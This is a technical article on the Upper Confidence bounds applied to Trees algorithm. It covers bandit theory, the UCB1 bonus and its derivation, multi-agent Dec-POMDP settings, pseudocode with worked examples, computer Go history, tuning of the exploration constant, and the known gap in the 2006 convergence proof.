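# Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees (UCT) and the use of its visit-count bonus in multi-agent decisions

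## Background: bandits, search trees and teams with partial views

Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees (UCT) is an algorithm that chooses an action by simulating many possible futures and storing them in a tree. At each branching point, it adds a bonus to each action's average reward and tries the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an action is tried more often. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT for games and large planning problems. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for mathematical reasoning with language models, uses the same rule to choose which partial proof to extend.

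UCT's visit-count bonus addresses a problem older than UCT. An agent has a limited number of trials and must divide them between actions that look good so far and actions with little evidence for or against them. A further question is how the problem changes when several agents must solve it together, each making its own choices from its own view of the situation.

### One agent, no future: the bandit

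The multi-armed bandit is the simplest version of the question. An agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions, or "arms". Each time it takes action $i$, it receives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution it does not know, with a fixed mean $\mu_i$. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". The problem is hard because the agent learns only about the action it took. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives medical treatment as the standard example, in which a doctor sees how a patient fares on one treatment but never how the same patient would have fared on another.

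Regret measures how well an agent copes with this. It is the reward lost by not having always taken the best action. Write $\mu^*$ for the best mean, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap between action $i$ and the best one, and $n_i$ for the number of times the agent has tried action $i$ (its visit count, which papers on tree search usually write as $N$). The expected regret after $t$ trials is then

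$$R_t = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[n_i].$$

So to bound the regret it is enough to bound how often the agent takes each inferior action.

One obvious strategy is to explore for a while and then commit to whichever action did best, but the right length for the exploring phase depends on the total number of trials and on the gap, and the agent usually knows neither. Another is to take a random action on some fixed share of trials, say 5%, and the best-looking action otherwise. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that the regret of this second strategy grows linearly, because the agent keeps taking random actions at the same rate.

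Their own rule, UCB1, has no randomness in it. The agent tries every action once, and from then on takes the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the action's average reward so far and $t$ is the number of trials so far. An action can come out on top because its average is high or because the agent has barely tried it, and, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) observes, either is a good reason to choose it.

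Suppose that after 100 trials, action A has an average of 0.60 from 80 tries and action B has an average of 0.50 from 20 tries. Their bonuses are about 0.34 and 0.68, so the totals are 0.94 for A and 1.18 for B, and UCB1 chooses B even though its average is lower. If both averages stayed the same, UCB1 would choose B for 29 trials in a row, bringing it to 49 tries, before returning to A.

### Where the square root comes from

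The bonus is the margin of error of an average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent draws between 0 and 1 can fall below its true mean $\mu$:

$$P(\bar{X}_n \le \mu - a) \le e^{-2na^2},$$

and the same limit holds for straying above the mean. Now turn this around and ask how large the margin $a$ must be for the chance of a miss to be at most $t^{-4}$. Setting $e^{-2na^2} = t^{-4}$ gives $2na^2 = 4 \ln t$, and so $a = \sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$, which is the UCB1 bonus. The average plus the bonus is therefore an optimistic estimate that the true mean very rarely exceeds.

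Because of the $n$ in the denominator, trying an action four times as often halves its margin of error. The $\ln t$ in the numerator raises the required confidence as the trials go on. If the agent stops trying an action, that action's bonus slowly grows until the agent tries it again, so UCB1 never permanently excludes an action.

Auer and colleagues use the fourth power of $t$ because Hoeffding's inequality requires an $n$ fixed in advance, whereas here $n$ depends on chance, since an agent tends to drop an action after a few bad draws. Their proof therefore allows for every pair of visit counts that the best action and an inferior one could have by trial $t$. There are at most $t^2$ such pairs, each with a chance of at most $2t^{-4}$ that one of the two averages is too far off, so the total is at most $2t^{-2}$, which sums over all $t$ to $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. The 2025 textbook handles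 the two actions separately, so it needs only $t^{-3}$ and gets a slightly smaller bonus, $\sqrt{3 \ln t / (2n)}$. The form of the bonus comes from the inequality, while the constant 2 depends mostly on how the proof counts the cases.

The guarantee follows quickly. Once the agent has tried an inferior action $8 \ln t / \Delta_i^2$ times, its bonus is no more than half the gap. Even if its average is too high by the whole bonus, its total cannot exceed $\mu^*$, while the best action's total stays above $\mu^*$ unless its own average has strayed too low. So from then on the agent takes the inferior action only after one of those rare misses, and

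$$\mathbb{E}[n_i] \le \frac{8 \ln t}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Take two actions that pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6, one of the easy cases in Auer and colleagues' experiments. The bound allows about 823 tries of the worse action after 10,000 trials, and only about 1,232 after a million. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, one of their hard cases, the bound after 10,000 trials is about 7,373, which hardly constrains anything. Small gaps take many trials to detect, and no rule can avoid this entirely, because Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no strategy can do better than logarithmic regret in the long run. However, the constant in UCB1's bound is at least sixteen times the one Lai and Robbins achieved with rules that are much harder to compute.

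All this assumes that the rewards of each action are independent and identically distributed, but Auer and colleagues note that the proof holds under somewhat weaker conditions. Rewards of different actions may depend on one another, and so may the rewards of a single action $i$, provided that the expected value of its next reward, given all the earlier ones, is always $\mu_i$. The proof does require each action's mean to stay fixed, and inside a search tree the means drift because the choices further down are still improving.

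### Choices that lead to further choices

Unlike in a bandit, an agent's actions in a Markov decision process can affect what it faces next. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward for taking an action in a state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

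A simulator (or "generative model") is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward, drawn with the right probabilities. It doesn't have to list those probabilities, which helps in a game or a warehouse with billions of states, but someone has to supply the simulator. *TreeIRL* (2025), which applies tree search to urban driving, describes planning by simulated runs as requiring a complete model of the environment, or at least an estimate of one.

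A search tree has the current state at its root, a branch for each action, and below each branch the states that the action can lead to. The program records a visit count and an average reward for every branch. When a simulated run leaves the recorded part of the tree, the program finishes it with a default rule, often random moves, and uses the reward it collects as a sample of the last recorded state's value. This final stretch is called a rollout, although some writers use the word for the whole simulated run. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (Wu, 2026) argues that the program could keep the same counts and averages in a plain table instead of a tree, and that the default rule is the agent's policy in states where it has learned nothing yet.

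The bandit question matters more in a tree than in a single choice because reductions in work multiply with depth. Kocsis and Szepesvári calculate that if a search can ignore half of the actions at every level, a lookahead of depth $D$ takes $(1/2)^D$ of the full work, or about a thousandth for ten levels. To ignore the correct half, the search has to identify bad actions early without discarding a good one after an unlucky start.

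### Two robots and one crate

Two robots work in separate aisles of a warehouse. A crate too heavy for either to lift alone stands between the aisles, and each aisle holds small parcels that one robot can carry. At each step, each robot either tries to lift the crate or carries a parcel. The team earns 1 if both robots lift the crate together, 0.2 for each parcel carried, and nothing for an attempt to lift the crate alone. The example is adapted from *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which warehouse robots must together lift a package that none can lift alone.

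If nothing else varies, this is a bandit with two players. There are four joint actions (one action for each agent), and the best of them pays 1. Now take a robot that keeps averages only for its own two actions. If its partner lifts a fraction $p$ of the time, lifting earns $0.2 + 0.8p$ on average and carrying a parcel earns $0.4 - 0.2p$. Lifting looks worse until the partner lifts more than a fifth of the time, and the partner faces the same problem. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes more generally that exploring in a team raises the added question of how far the agents should coordinate their exploration. Coordination gets harder as the team grows. With ten robots and a crate that needs all ten, only one joint action in 1,024 succeeds. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*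 (2026) starts from the observation that in many team tasks only a tiny part of the possibilities leads to successful coordination.

*Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) gives every player a version of UCB1 that scores joint actions, and shows that this rule benefits more from shared rewards than from letting players see each other's actions. In one setting the players cannot see each other's actions but all receive the same reward. They agree beforehand on an order for trying each joint action once and on a way to break ties. Because they then make identical calculations from identical numbers, each can work out what the others are doing, and the regret is logarithmic, as it would be for a single player choosing among the joint actions. In another setting the players see each other's actions, but each receives a separate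 random draw of the reward, so their averages differ. One robot may favour lifting a crate together while the other favours two parcels, and the first then tries to lift the crate alone. The paper proves that the same rule has linear regret in some cases of this kind. A simpler method, which explores on a fixed schedule and then commits, comes close to logarithmic regret even when the players see neither the actions nor the rewards of the others.

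### When nobody sees the whole warehouse

Real teams are usually worse off than that. Let either aisle now be blocked or clear from one step to the next, with the crate within a robot's reach only when its own aisle is clear. Each robot sees its own aisle and nothing of the other's. The standard model for this situation is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; first published in 2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined with much the same picture in mind: two robots pushing a box, for whom talking takes time that they could spend pushing. A Dec-POMDP consists of:

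- a set of agents, here the two robots;
- a set of states, where a state is the full truth about the situation (both aisles, both robots, the crate and the parcels);
- a set of actions for each agent, which together make up the joint actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action;
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action;
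- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent never sees the state, so it must choose actions based on its local history, the sequence of its own observations and actions. A robot that found its aisle blocked two steps ago may have good reason to act differently from one that didn't, even if both see the same thing now. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, each mapping local histories to actions.

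With two observations and two actions per robot, a three-step task gives each robot 7 possible observation histories to plan for. Each robot then has 128 possible policies, and the pair has 16,384 combinations. With five steps, each robot has 31 histories and the pair has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. A sensible method would not check every combination, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for any algorithm. With two or more agents, it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and probably means doubly exponential time in the worst case. If every agent could see the full state, the team would amount to a single agent choosing joint actions in an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time.

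The usual compromise is centralized training with decentralized execution. The agents learn in a simulator, where the learning algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions, and afterwards each agent acts on its local history alone. During training, the algorithm has access to the state of both aisles and can record that the lift failed because the second robot's way was blocked. During execution, the first robot can observe only its own aisle. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and notes that it seems never to have been formally defined; his own usage covers any information that is available during learning but not during execution. The restriction on execution is serious because neither robot can carry out a policy such as "lift when both aisles are clear", which would be excellent for a controller that sees both aisles.

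Tree search of the kind Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed assumes an easier setting, in which a single decision-maker chooses every action and the state is visible. Zhao and colleagues note that tree searches built on visit counts typically assume access to the global state at every node. The search also needs a simulator that it can reset to the same starting state and run thousands of times before the agent takes a single real action.

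## Running UCT step by step

UCT builds its tree one simulated run at a time. Kocsis and Szepesvári treat each node as a separate bandit problem, in which the reward for an action is the total reward from that point to the end of the run. A run is therefore a series of bandit choices starting at the root, and its result counts as one trial for each choice.

### The procedure

For each state $s$ in the tree, the program stores $N(s)$, the number of times it has chosen an action there. For each action $a$ in that state, it stores a visit count $N(s,a)$ and an average reward $Q(s,a)$. All of these start at zero and change only after a run finishes. Kocsis and Szepesvári also keep separate records for the same state at different depths, because the value of a state can depend on how many steps remain.

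Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, divide a run into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program takes the action with the highest average plus bonus, gets the next state and a reward from the simulator, and does the same again in that state.
2. **Expansion.** When the run reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the program adds a node for it.
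3. **Evaluation.** The program estimates the value of the new state, usually with a rollout. If a good evaluation function exists, it can use that instead.
4. **Backup.** The program goes back up the path and updates the counts and averages of every action it took on the way down.

In pseudocode, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor (1 if later rewards count in full):

```
PLAN(root)
    add root to the tree
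    repeat until time runs out
        RUN(root)
    return the action a with the highest Q(root, a)

RUN(s)
    if s is terminal: return 0
    if s is not in the tree:
        add s, with all its counts at zero
        return EVALUATE(s)
    if some action in s has N(s, a) = 0:
        a <- one of those actions, at random
    else:
        a <- the action with the highest
             Q(s, a) + sqrt(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))
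    (next, r) <- SIMULATE(s, a)
    q <- r + gamma * RUN(next)
    N(s)    <- N(s) + 1
    N(s, a) <- N(s, a) + 1
    Q(s, a) <- Q(s, a) + (q - Q(s, a)) / N(s, a)
    return q
```

This version assumes that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the total can exceed 1, and the bonus has to grow with it.

The pseudocode differs slightly from Kocsis and Szepesvári's method because it adds one node per run. They left open where a run should stop, and in their sailing experiments they ended it at random, with a probability that fell as the current state gathered visits. The one-node rule comes from Coulom's 2006 paper, *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, which also gave the wider family of methods the name Monte-Carlo tree search. UCT is the version that uses a UCB1-style rule for selection. A search typically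 takes 1,000 to 10,000 runs, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020).

### Untried actions

An action with no visits would make the program divide by zero. Implementations usually give an unvisited action an infinite score, so the program tries every action at a node once before comparing any of them.

Trying every action once takes many simulations when there are many actions. On an empty 9×9 Go board, a node needs 81 visits before the formula affects which move is chosen, and most nodes deep in the tree never get that many. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly replaced the infinite score of untried moves with a fixed number, the first-play urgency, in MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. If this number is 1.0, a move that scores above 1.0 gets another try even if other moves from the same node are still untried.

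MoGo's developers tested several urgency values in games against GNU Go, an older program built on hand-written Go knowledge, with 70,000 runs per move. MoGo won 36% of its games with an urgency of 0.8, 45% with 1.0, 43.4% with 1.1 and 37.5% with 1.4. The standard deviations are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so a value near 1 probably helps, but the results for 1.0 and 1.1 are too close to tell which is better. MoGo used a variant of UCB1 whose bonus is at most about 35% as large as the original. With the full UCB1 bonus, nearly every move it had tried would score above an urgency of 1.0 for a long time, so the program would keep returning to the first moves it happened to try.

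### One selection, with numbers

Suppose a node has 10 visits and three actions. A has an average of 0.6 from 6 visits, B has 0.5 from 3 visits, and C has 0.2 from 1 visit. Since $2 \ln 10 \approx 4.61$, the bonuses for A, B and C are $\sqrt{4.61/6}$, $\sqrt{4.61/3}$ and $\sqrt{4.61/1}$.

| Action | Visits | Average | Bonus | Score | Next score if C's run returns 0 | Next score if C's run returns 1 |
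|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.65 | 2.15 |

The program chooses C, although C looks worst, because one visit is very little evidence.

Suppose the run through C ends with a reward of 0. The node now has 11 visits and C has 2, with an average of $(0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1$. C's bonus drops from 2.15 to 1.55, while the bonuses of A and B rise slightly because the logarithm uses 11 instead of 10. The program chooses B next. If the run had returned 1, C's average would have risen to 0.6 and the program would have chosen C again. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, the program also includes the same 0 or 1 in the average of every action higher up the path.

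If C's run returns 1 and time runs out, the program must choose a move when A and C both have an average of 0.6, A from 6 visits and C from 2. Kocsis and Szepesvári return the action with the highest average, so A and C tie. Many programs instead return the most visited action, which is A. Plaat defends this rule by arguing that an action gets many visits only if it keeps a high average, whereas a high average alone may come from a few lucky runs. The two rules usually pick the same action. According to Browne and colleagues, the Go program Erica kept searching whenever they didn't, which raised its winning rate against GNU Go from 47% to 55%.

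### Concentrating without giving up

If the three averages stayed at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the rule would give A, B and C about 52, 34 and 14 of the first 100 visits. Over the first 10,000 visits, their shares would be about 90%, 9% and 1%, so the search would concentrate on A but still visit C about 90 times.

Although C looks bad so far, the 90 runs give the search a chance to find a strong continuation below it. Each visit to C extends the tree there. If a strong continuation exists, later runs will start to choose it, C's average will rise, and the program will return to C more often. Some Go programs before UCT avoided such runs by cutting off any move whose chance of being the best had fallen below a threshold. Coulom argues that this is dangerous in a tree, because a move can look bad under random play until the search finds a strong follow-up.

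Visits to weak actions lower the parent's estimate of this node, because that estimate is an average over all the runs that passed through it. With the visits divided as above, the average is about 0.51 after 100 visits and 0.59 after 10,000, whereas always choosing A would give 0.6. This drift makes UCT harder to analyse than a bandit.

UCT passes up the average value of a node's runs rather than the value of its best action, because the average is more accurate when a node has had few runs. Coulom measured both on 1,500 Go positions, comparing each estimate with one from a search twice as long. After 128 runs, the average was too low by 3.3 points of Go score, while the maximum was too high by 37 points, because with so few runs the best-looking move is mostly the luckiest one. By 262,144 runs, the average was 0.6 points too low and the maximum 0.25 points too high. The maximum eventually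 becomes the better estimate, but at any point in the search most nodes have had few runs. Coulom's own program used a mixture of the two.

### The opponent's nodes

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses the move at every second node along a path and wants the searching player to lose. If the program used the same rule at those nodes, it would plan as if the opponent were helping.

Suppose the node in the table is the opponent's and its averages are still the searching player's rewards. From the opponent's side, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The bonuses do not change, so the scores are 1.28, 1.74 and 2.95. The program chooses C again, but now C also has the highest average, and over time most visits will go there. The node's value to the searching player then falls towards 0.2 instead of rising towards 0.6.

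Programmers make the search choose the opponent's moves in the opponent's interest in several ways. Kocsis and Szepesvári use the negative of the estimated values at the opponent's nodes. MoGo replaces the reward $v$ with $1 - v$ at each level as it passes the result up the tree. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, an overview of the field up to about 2011, keeps all values from Black's point of view, subtracts the bonus at White's nodes and picks the lowest total there. A programmer using this last version can easily make the mistake of adding the bonus at White's nodes instead of subtracting it. Rarely tried replies then look worse for White, so the search neglects the replies whose values are least certain. Teammates who share a single reward need no change of sign.

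### Uniform sampling and alpha-beta

The simplest alternative to UCT is to try all actions equally often. This values a move as if the opponent chose replies at random, and more runs make the averages more precise without correcting that error. Suppose move X allows three replies, after which the searching player wins 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, while move Y wins 50% of the time whatever the opponent does. Uniform sampling values X at 63% and Y at 50%, so it prefers X. But a competent opponent always picks the third reply, so X is really worth 10%. With UCT, about 86 of the first 100 visits to the node after X go to that reply, which brings the average there down to about 22%, and it keeps falling with more visits.

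The traditional method for games like chess is minimax, which works backwards from the end of the game and takes the highest value where the player moves and the lowest where the opponent does. Alpha-beta search gives the same answer with less work. Once it has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move. A tree with $B$ actions per node and depth $D$ has $B^D$ final positions, and in the best case alpha-beta examines only about $B^{D/2}$ of them.

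In a real game the tree is far too deep to search completely, so alpha-beta stops at some depth and relies on an evaluation function. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that minimax builds a uniform tree to a fixed depth, while a tree search built on sampled games can go deeper along promising lines and needs no evaluation function. The sampled search is also easier to stop early. Wang and Gelly point out that an alpha-beta search that runs out of time may not have looked at some of the first moves, although repeating the search at increasing depths partly solves this.

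Plaat presents a formulation by Huang in which alpha-beta and UCT both consist of repeated runs from the root to a leaf. The two methods choose the next branch differently, and alpha-beta passes a pair of bounds back up the tree while UCT passes counts and averages. The bounds are certain, so alpha-beta can discard a branch permanently, but UCT has to keep checking because its averages are uncertain.

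Averages are least reliable when a single reply decides the outcome. If only one of 35 replies refutes a move, that reply barely lowers the move's average over the first few dozen runs. Such traps, in which a player loses within a few moves, are common in chess but relatively rare in Go. This may explain why, in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), UCT easily beat minimax on artificial game trees but did poorly at chess against a shallow minimax search, even with a high-quality evaluation function.

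### The experiments of 2006

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on two kinds of problem that were small enough for them to know the right answers.

The first was a family of random game trees known as P-games. Every move has a value hidden from the players, drawn from 0 to 127 for one player and from −127 to 0 for the other. At the end of the game, the sign of the sum of the values along the path decides the winner. The design imitates games like Go, where the players count up the whole board at the end.

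One experiment compared UCT with alpha-beta, with uniform sampling, and with a version of uniform sampling that passes the maximum or minimum value up the tree instead of the average. One set of trees had two moves per position and a depth of 20, or about a million final positions. The other had eight moves per position and a depth of 8, or about 17 million. The experiment used 200 trees of each shape, ran each algorithm 200 times on every tree, and recorded how often it would have chosen a wrong move if stopped after a given number of iterations.

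On both tree shapes, UCT's failure rate reached zero after about as many iterations as the number of final positions alpha-beta had to examine. UCT could be faster than alpha-beta if a small failure rate was acceptable. Uniform sampling levelled off at a substantial failure rate, as the example of moves X and Y would suggest. Passing up the maximum or minimum made uniform sampling worse over the run lengths tested, although that version would eventually find the right move. Its worse results fit Coulom's measurements in Go.

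They then varied the depth $D$ from 4 to 20 and the number of moves $B$ from 2 to 8. The number of iterations that UCT needed grew roughly in proportion to $B^{D/2}$. This expression equals 1,024 and 4,096 for the two main tree shapes, but it only describes how the number of iterations grows, so these values are not the iteration counts themselves.

Two details limit what we can conclude from this. First, Kocsis and Szepesvári replaced the square root in the UCB1 bonus with a power that rises from 1/2 at the root towards 1 near the end of the game, so well-visited actions deep in the tree get a much smaller bonus. After 100 visits to a node and 50 to an action, the bonus is about 0.30 at the root, but only about 0.10 one move before the end of a 20-move game. Second, averages work well in P-games. Two games that share their first 15 moves share 15 of the 20 values that decide the winner,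 so a sample of games from a position is a good guide to the rest. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* predicts that UCT will do best when the outcomes within a large branch resemble one another, as they do in P-games.

The second problem involved chance but no opponent. A sailing boat must cross a grid at the lowest cost while the wind keeps changing. At each point it can move in any of the eight directions except straight into the wind, and each move costs between 1 and 8.6 depending on the wind. A state consists of the boat's position, one of eight wind directions and one of three values for the tack, so the largest grid, 40 by 40, has 38,400 states.

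Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with ARTDP, a method based on dynamic programming, and with PG-ID, an earlier sampling search by Péret and Garcia. They counted the simulator calls each needed before the average cost of its chosen moves, over 1,000 random states, came within 0.1 of the optimum. UCT needed significantly fewer calls than either and could handle much larger grids. Péret and Garcia had already found that, on this problem, searching deeper with uniform sampling could lead to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes the same effect in minimax searches of some artificial games.

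UCT had help here too, because when a run stopped, the program could look up an estimate within 10% of the true optimal value instead of finishing the run with random moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári also multiplied the bonus by 10, explaining that the multiplier should be an upper bound on the total reward. Since every move has a cost of at least 1, any route of more than ten moves exceeds that bound, so on the larger grids the setting was a rule of thumb that happened to work. Their convergence theorem did not cover this kind of problem either.

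UCT benefits from its records only if later runs return to the same states. Kocsis and Szepesvári note that when this rarely happens, UCT does no better than uniform sampling. This is a serious concern in problems with many random outcomes or many joint actions.

### Computer Go after 2006

Go was the natural game to try UCT on. A typical position has around 200 legal moves, and nobody had written an evaluation function that let a program play better than a beginner. Programs that worked like chess programs were stuck at the level of weak amateurs.

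Coulom's Crazy Stone won a computer tournament on 9×9 boards in 2006. It built its tree as described above but chose moves by their estimated probability of being better than the current best, not by UCB1. MoGo, which did use a UCB1-style rule, followed within months. It entered the 9×9 Computer Go Server in July 2006 with a rating of 1,650 and was the top program there by early August with 1,920 (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, *MoGo*, 2006). A 270-point difference means winning about 83% of games against the earlier version. MoGo won the gold medal in Go at the 2007 Computer Olympiad in Amsterdam, according to the Game AI Forum.

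MoGo's strength came only partly from its selection rule. When Wang and Gelly replaced random rollouts with ones that used small hand-written patterns to choose replies to the last move, MoGo's winning rate against GNU Go rose from 41% to 80%, a far larger gain than any they got from adjusting the bonus around its usual size. Later versions of MoGo also used RAVE (rapid action value estimation), which pools a move's results at a node across all the runs through that node in which the move came up at any later point. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* reports that with RAVE the best exploration constant for MoGo was zero, which means no bonus. A run with RAVE provides evidence even about many moves that the program did not choose at that node, so there was less need to try them deliberately.

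On small boards the new programs soon reached professional level. MoGo beat a professional in a fast 9×9 game in 2007, and in 2009 the program Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a player of the highest professional rank, without a handicap. The full 19×19 board was much harder. MoGo beat Zhou there in 2009, but with a handicap of seven stones. The best program on a popular Go server was by then a strong amateur, in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) still judged programs to be far weaker than the best humans.

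Progress then slowed until researchers added neural networks. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo kept the tree and the visit counts but used a different bonus, PUCT, which also depends on a neural network's rating of how promising each move is. Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games and replaced the random rollouts with a network's estimate of the position.

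## Choosing the form and size of the bonus

With the full UCB1 bonus, the program in the three-action example chose C, which had the worst average. If we multiply all three bonuses by 0.2, the scores become about 0.78 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.63 for C, and the program chooses A. The choice switches from A to B at a multiplier of about 0.28 and from B to C at about 0.33, so a small change in the multiplier can move the choice from the action with the best average to the one with the worst.

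The multiplier matters just as much over many runs. If the averages stay at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the full bonus gives A, B and C 52, 34 and 14 of the first 100 visits. A multiplier of 0.2 changes the split to about 85, 13 and 2. A multiplier of 5 changes it to about 37, 35 and 28, which is close to uniform sampling.

### Setting the constant

If the total reward of a run can vary over a range of width $R$ instead of 1, Hoeffding's margin of error is $R$ times as wide, so the bonus needs a multiplier of $R$. In their convergence theorem, Kocsis and Szepesvári assume $D$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so they multiply the bonus by $D$. A discount factor $\gamma$ lowers the maximum total to $(1-\gamma^D)/(1-\gamma)$, which for 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 8.8 instead of 20. Dividing all rewards by $R$ has the same effect as multiplying the bonus by $R$, and makes it easier to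 reuse a constant across problems.

The full range is often much too large in practice. Suppose the two warehouse robots plan 20 steps ahead, so the total reward can range from 0 to 20, but the best first action is worth only 1 more than the next best. After scaling, the gap is 1/20, and UCB1's limit on tries of the worse action is at least $8 \ln t / (1/20)^2 = 3{,}200 \ln t$. After 10,000 runs the limit is about 29,000, which is more than the number of runs, so it rules out nothing. It therefore makes sense to start from the full range and tune downwards, as MoGo's developers in effect did with their much smaller bonus.

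Domshlak and Feldman note in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (2013) that many applications of UCT were highly sensitive to the exploration constant. They cite Balla and Fern's 2009 work on real-time strategy games, where extensive tuning found no single value that worked reasonably well in all states.

The visit counts at the root can indicate a bad setting. If the counts are still nearly equal after thousands of runs, although the averages clearly differ, the bonus is probably too large. If one action takes almost every visit after the first few dozen runs, the bonus may be too small. Repeating the search with different random seeds is a good check. If each search strongly favors a different action, the choice depends on luck. The final test is still the quality of the chosen actions, because a search can produce sensible-looking counts and still miss something deeper in the tree.

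Another option is to let the program measure how noisy each action is. The bandit rule UCB-V uses the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of an action's rewards. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, writes its bonus as

$$\hat\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{1+n}} + \frac{3 \ln N}{1+n}.$$

For an action with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 1,000 of its parent's 10,000 visits, this bonus is about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for UCB1. But with only 10 visits it is about 2.6, twice the UCB1 bonus, because a few similar results are weak evidence that an action is predictable. The program has to store one extra number per node and still needs the range of the rewards.

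### Drift

Inside a tree, an action's mean drifts because the choices below it are still improving. In the three-action example, the node's average rose from about 0.51 after 100 visits to 0.59 after 10,000, and the node's parent treats that branch as one arm of a bandit.

This drift can make the parent favor the wrong action. Suppose the parent has another action that always pays 0.55. After 100 tries of each, the drifting branch has a lower average (0.51), although it is really worth 0.6. The bonus has to cover this bias as well as the random error. The rewards are also no longer independent, because each choice inside the branch depends on the results of earlier runs. An agent that chooses before its teammates faces a similar problem. It needs a larger bonus than they do because the value of its action depends on choices that are still improving.

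Kocsis and Szepesvári dealt with drift by listing conditions under which UCB1 still works. The expected average of each action must converge to some limit $\mu_i$. The average must also stay close to its expected value, in the sense that a bonus of the form

$$2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{s}},$$

where $s$ is the action's visit count, fails to cover the error with a probability of at most $t^{-4}$. Setting $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$ gives the usual UCB1 bonus, and stronger drift calls for a larger $C_p$. Finally, there must be some number of visits $N_0$ after which the bias is no more than half the bonus.

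Under these conditions, they prove that the expected number of tries of an inferior action is at most

$$\frac{64\, C_p^2 \ln n}{\Delta_i^2} + 2N_0 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

With the usual bonus, the first term is $32 \ln n/\Delta_i^2$, four times the corresponding term for a bandit without drift. The $2N_0$ term accounts for the period in which the averages are still misleading. The formula does not bound the length of this period, which is extremely long for some trees.

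### The 2006 theorem and its flaw

The main theorem of 2006 applies to a decision problem with $D$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It shows that when the bonus is multiplied by $D$, the error in the expected value at the root shrinks in proportion to $\ln n / n$, where $n$ is the number of runs, and the probability of choosing the wrong action goes to zero.

The proof is by induction on depth. A tree with one level is an ordinary bandit, so the conditions hold there by Hoeffding's inequality. For a deeper tree, the induction hypothesis is that they hold one level below the root. UCB1 then tries inferior actions rarely enough for each node's average to converge to the value of its best action. If that average also stays close to its expected value, the node meets the conditions as an arm of its parent, and the same argument applies one level up.

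Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the gap in this last step. The induction works only if the probability of an error of a given size in a node's average falls exponentially with the number of visits. This holds for independent rewards but generally not for the rewards that a bandit algorithm collects.

A small example shows why. Let action X always pay 0.5, and let action Y pay 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Suppose that Y happens to start with a long series of zeros. While its average is 0, UCB1 returns to it only when its bonus exceeds 0.5, so by trial $t$ the agent has tried it at most about $8 \ln t$ times. The chance that all of those tries pay 0 is about

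$$0.4^{\,8 \ln t} \approx t^{-7.3}.$$

In that case the agent's overall average is still close to 0.5 when it should be approaching 0.6. The chance of this is tiny, but it falls only as a power of $t$, so for large $t$ it is greater than an exponentially small probability. This happens because the logarithm in the bonus makes the agent return to an unlucky action so rarely.

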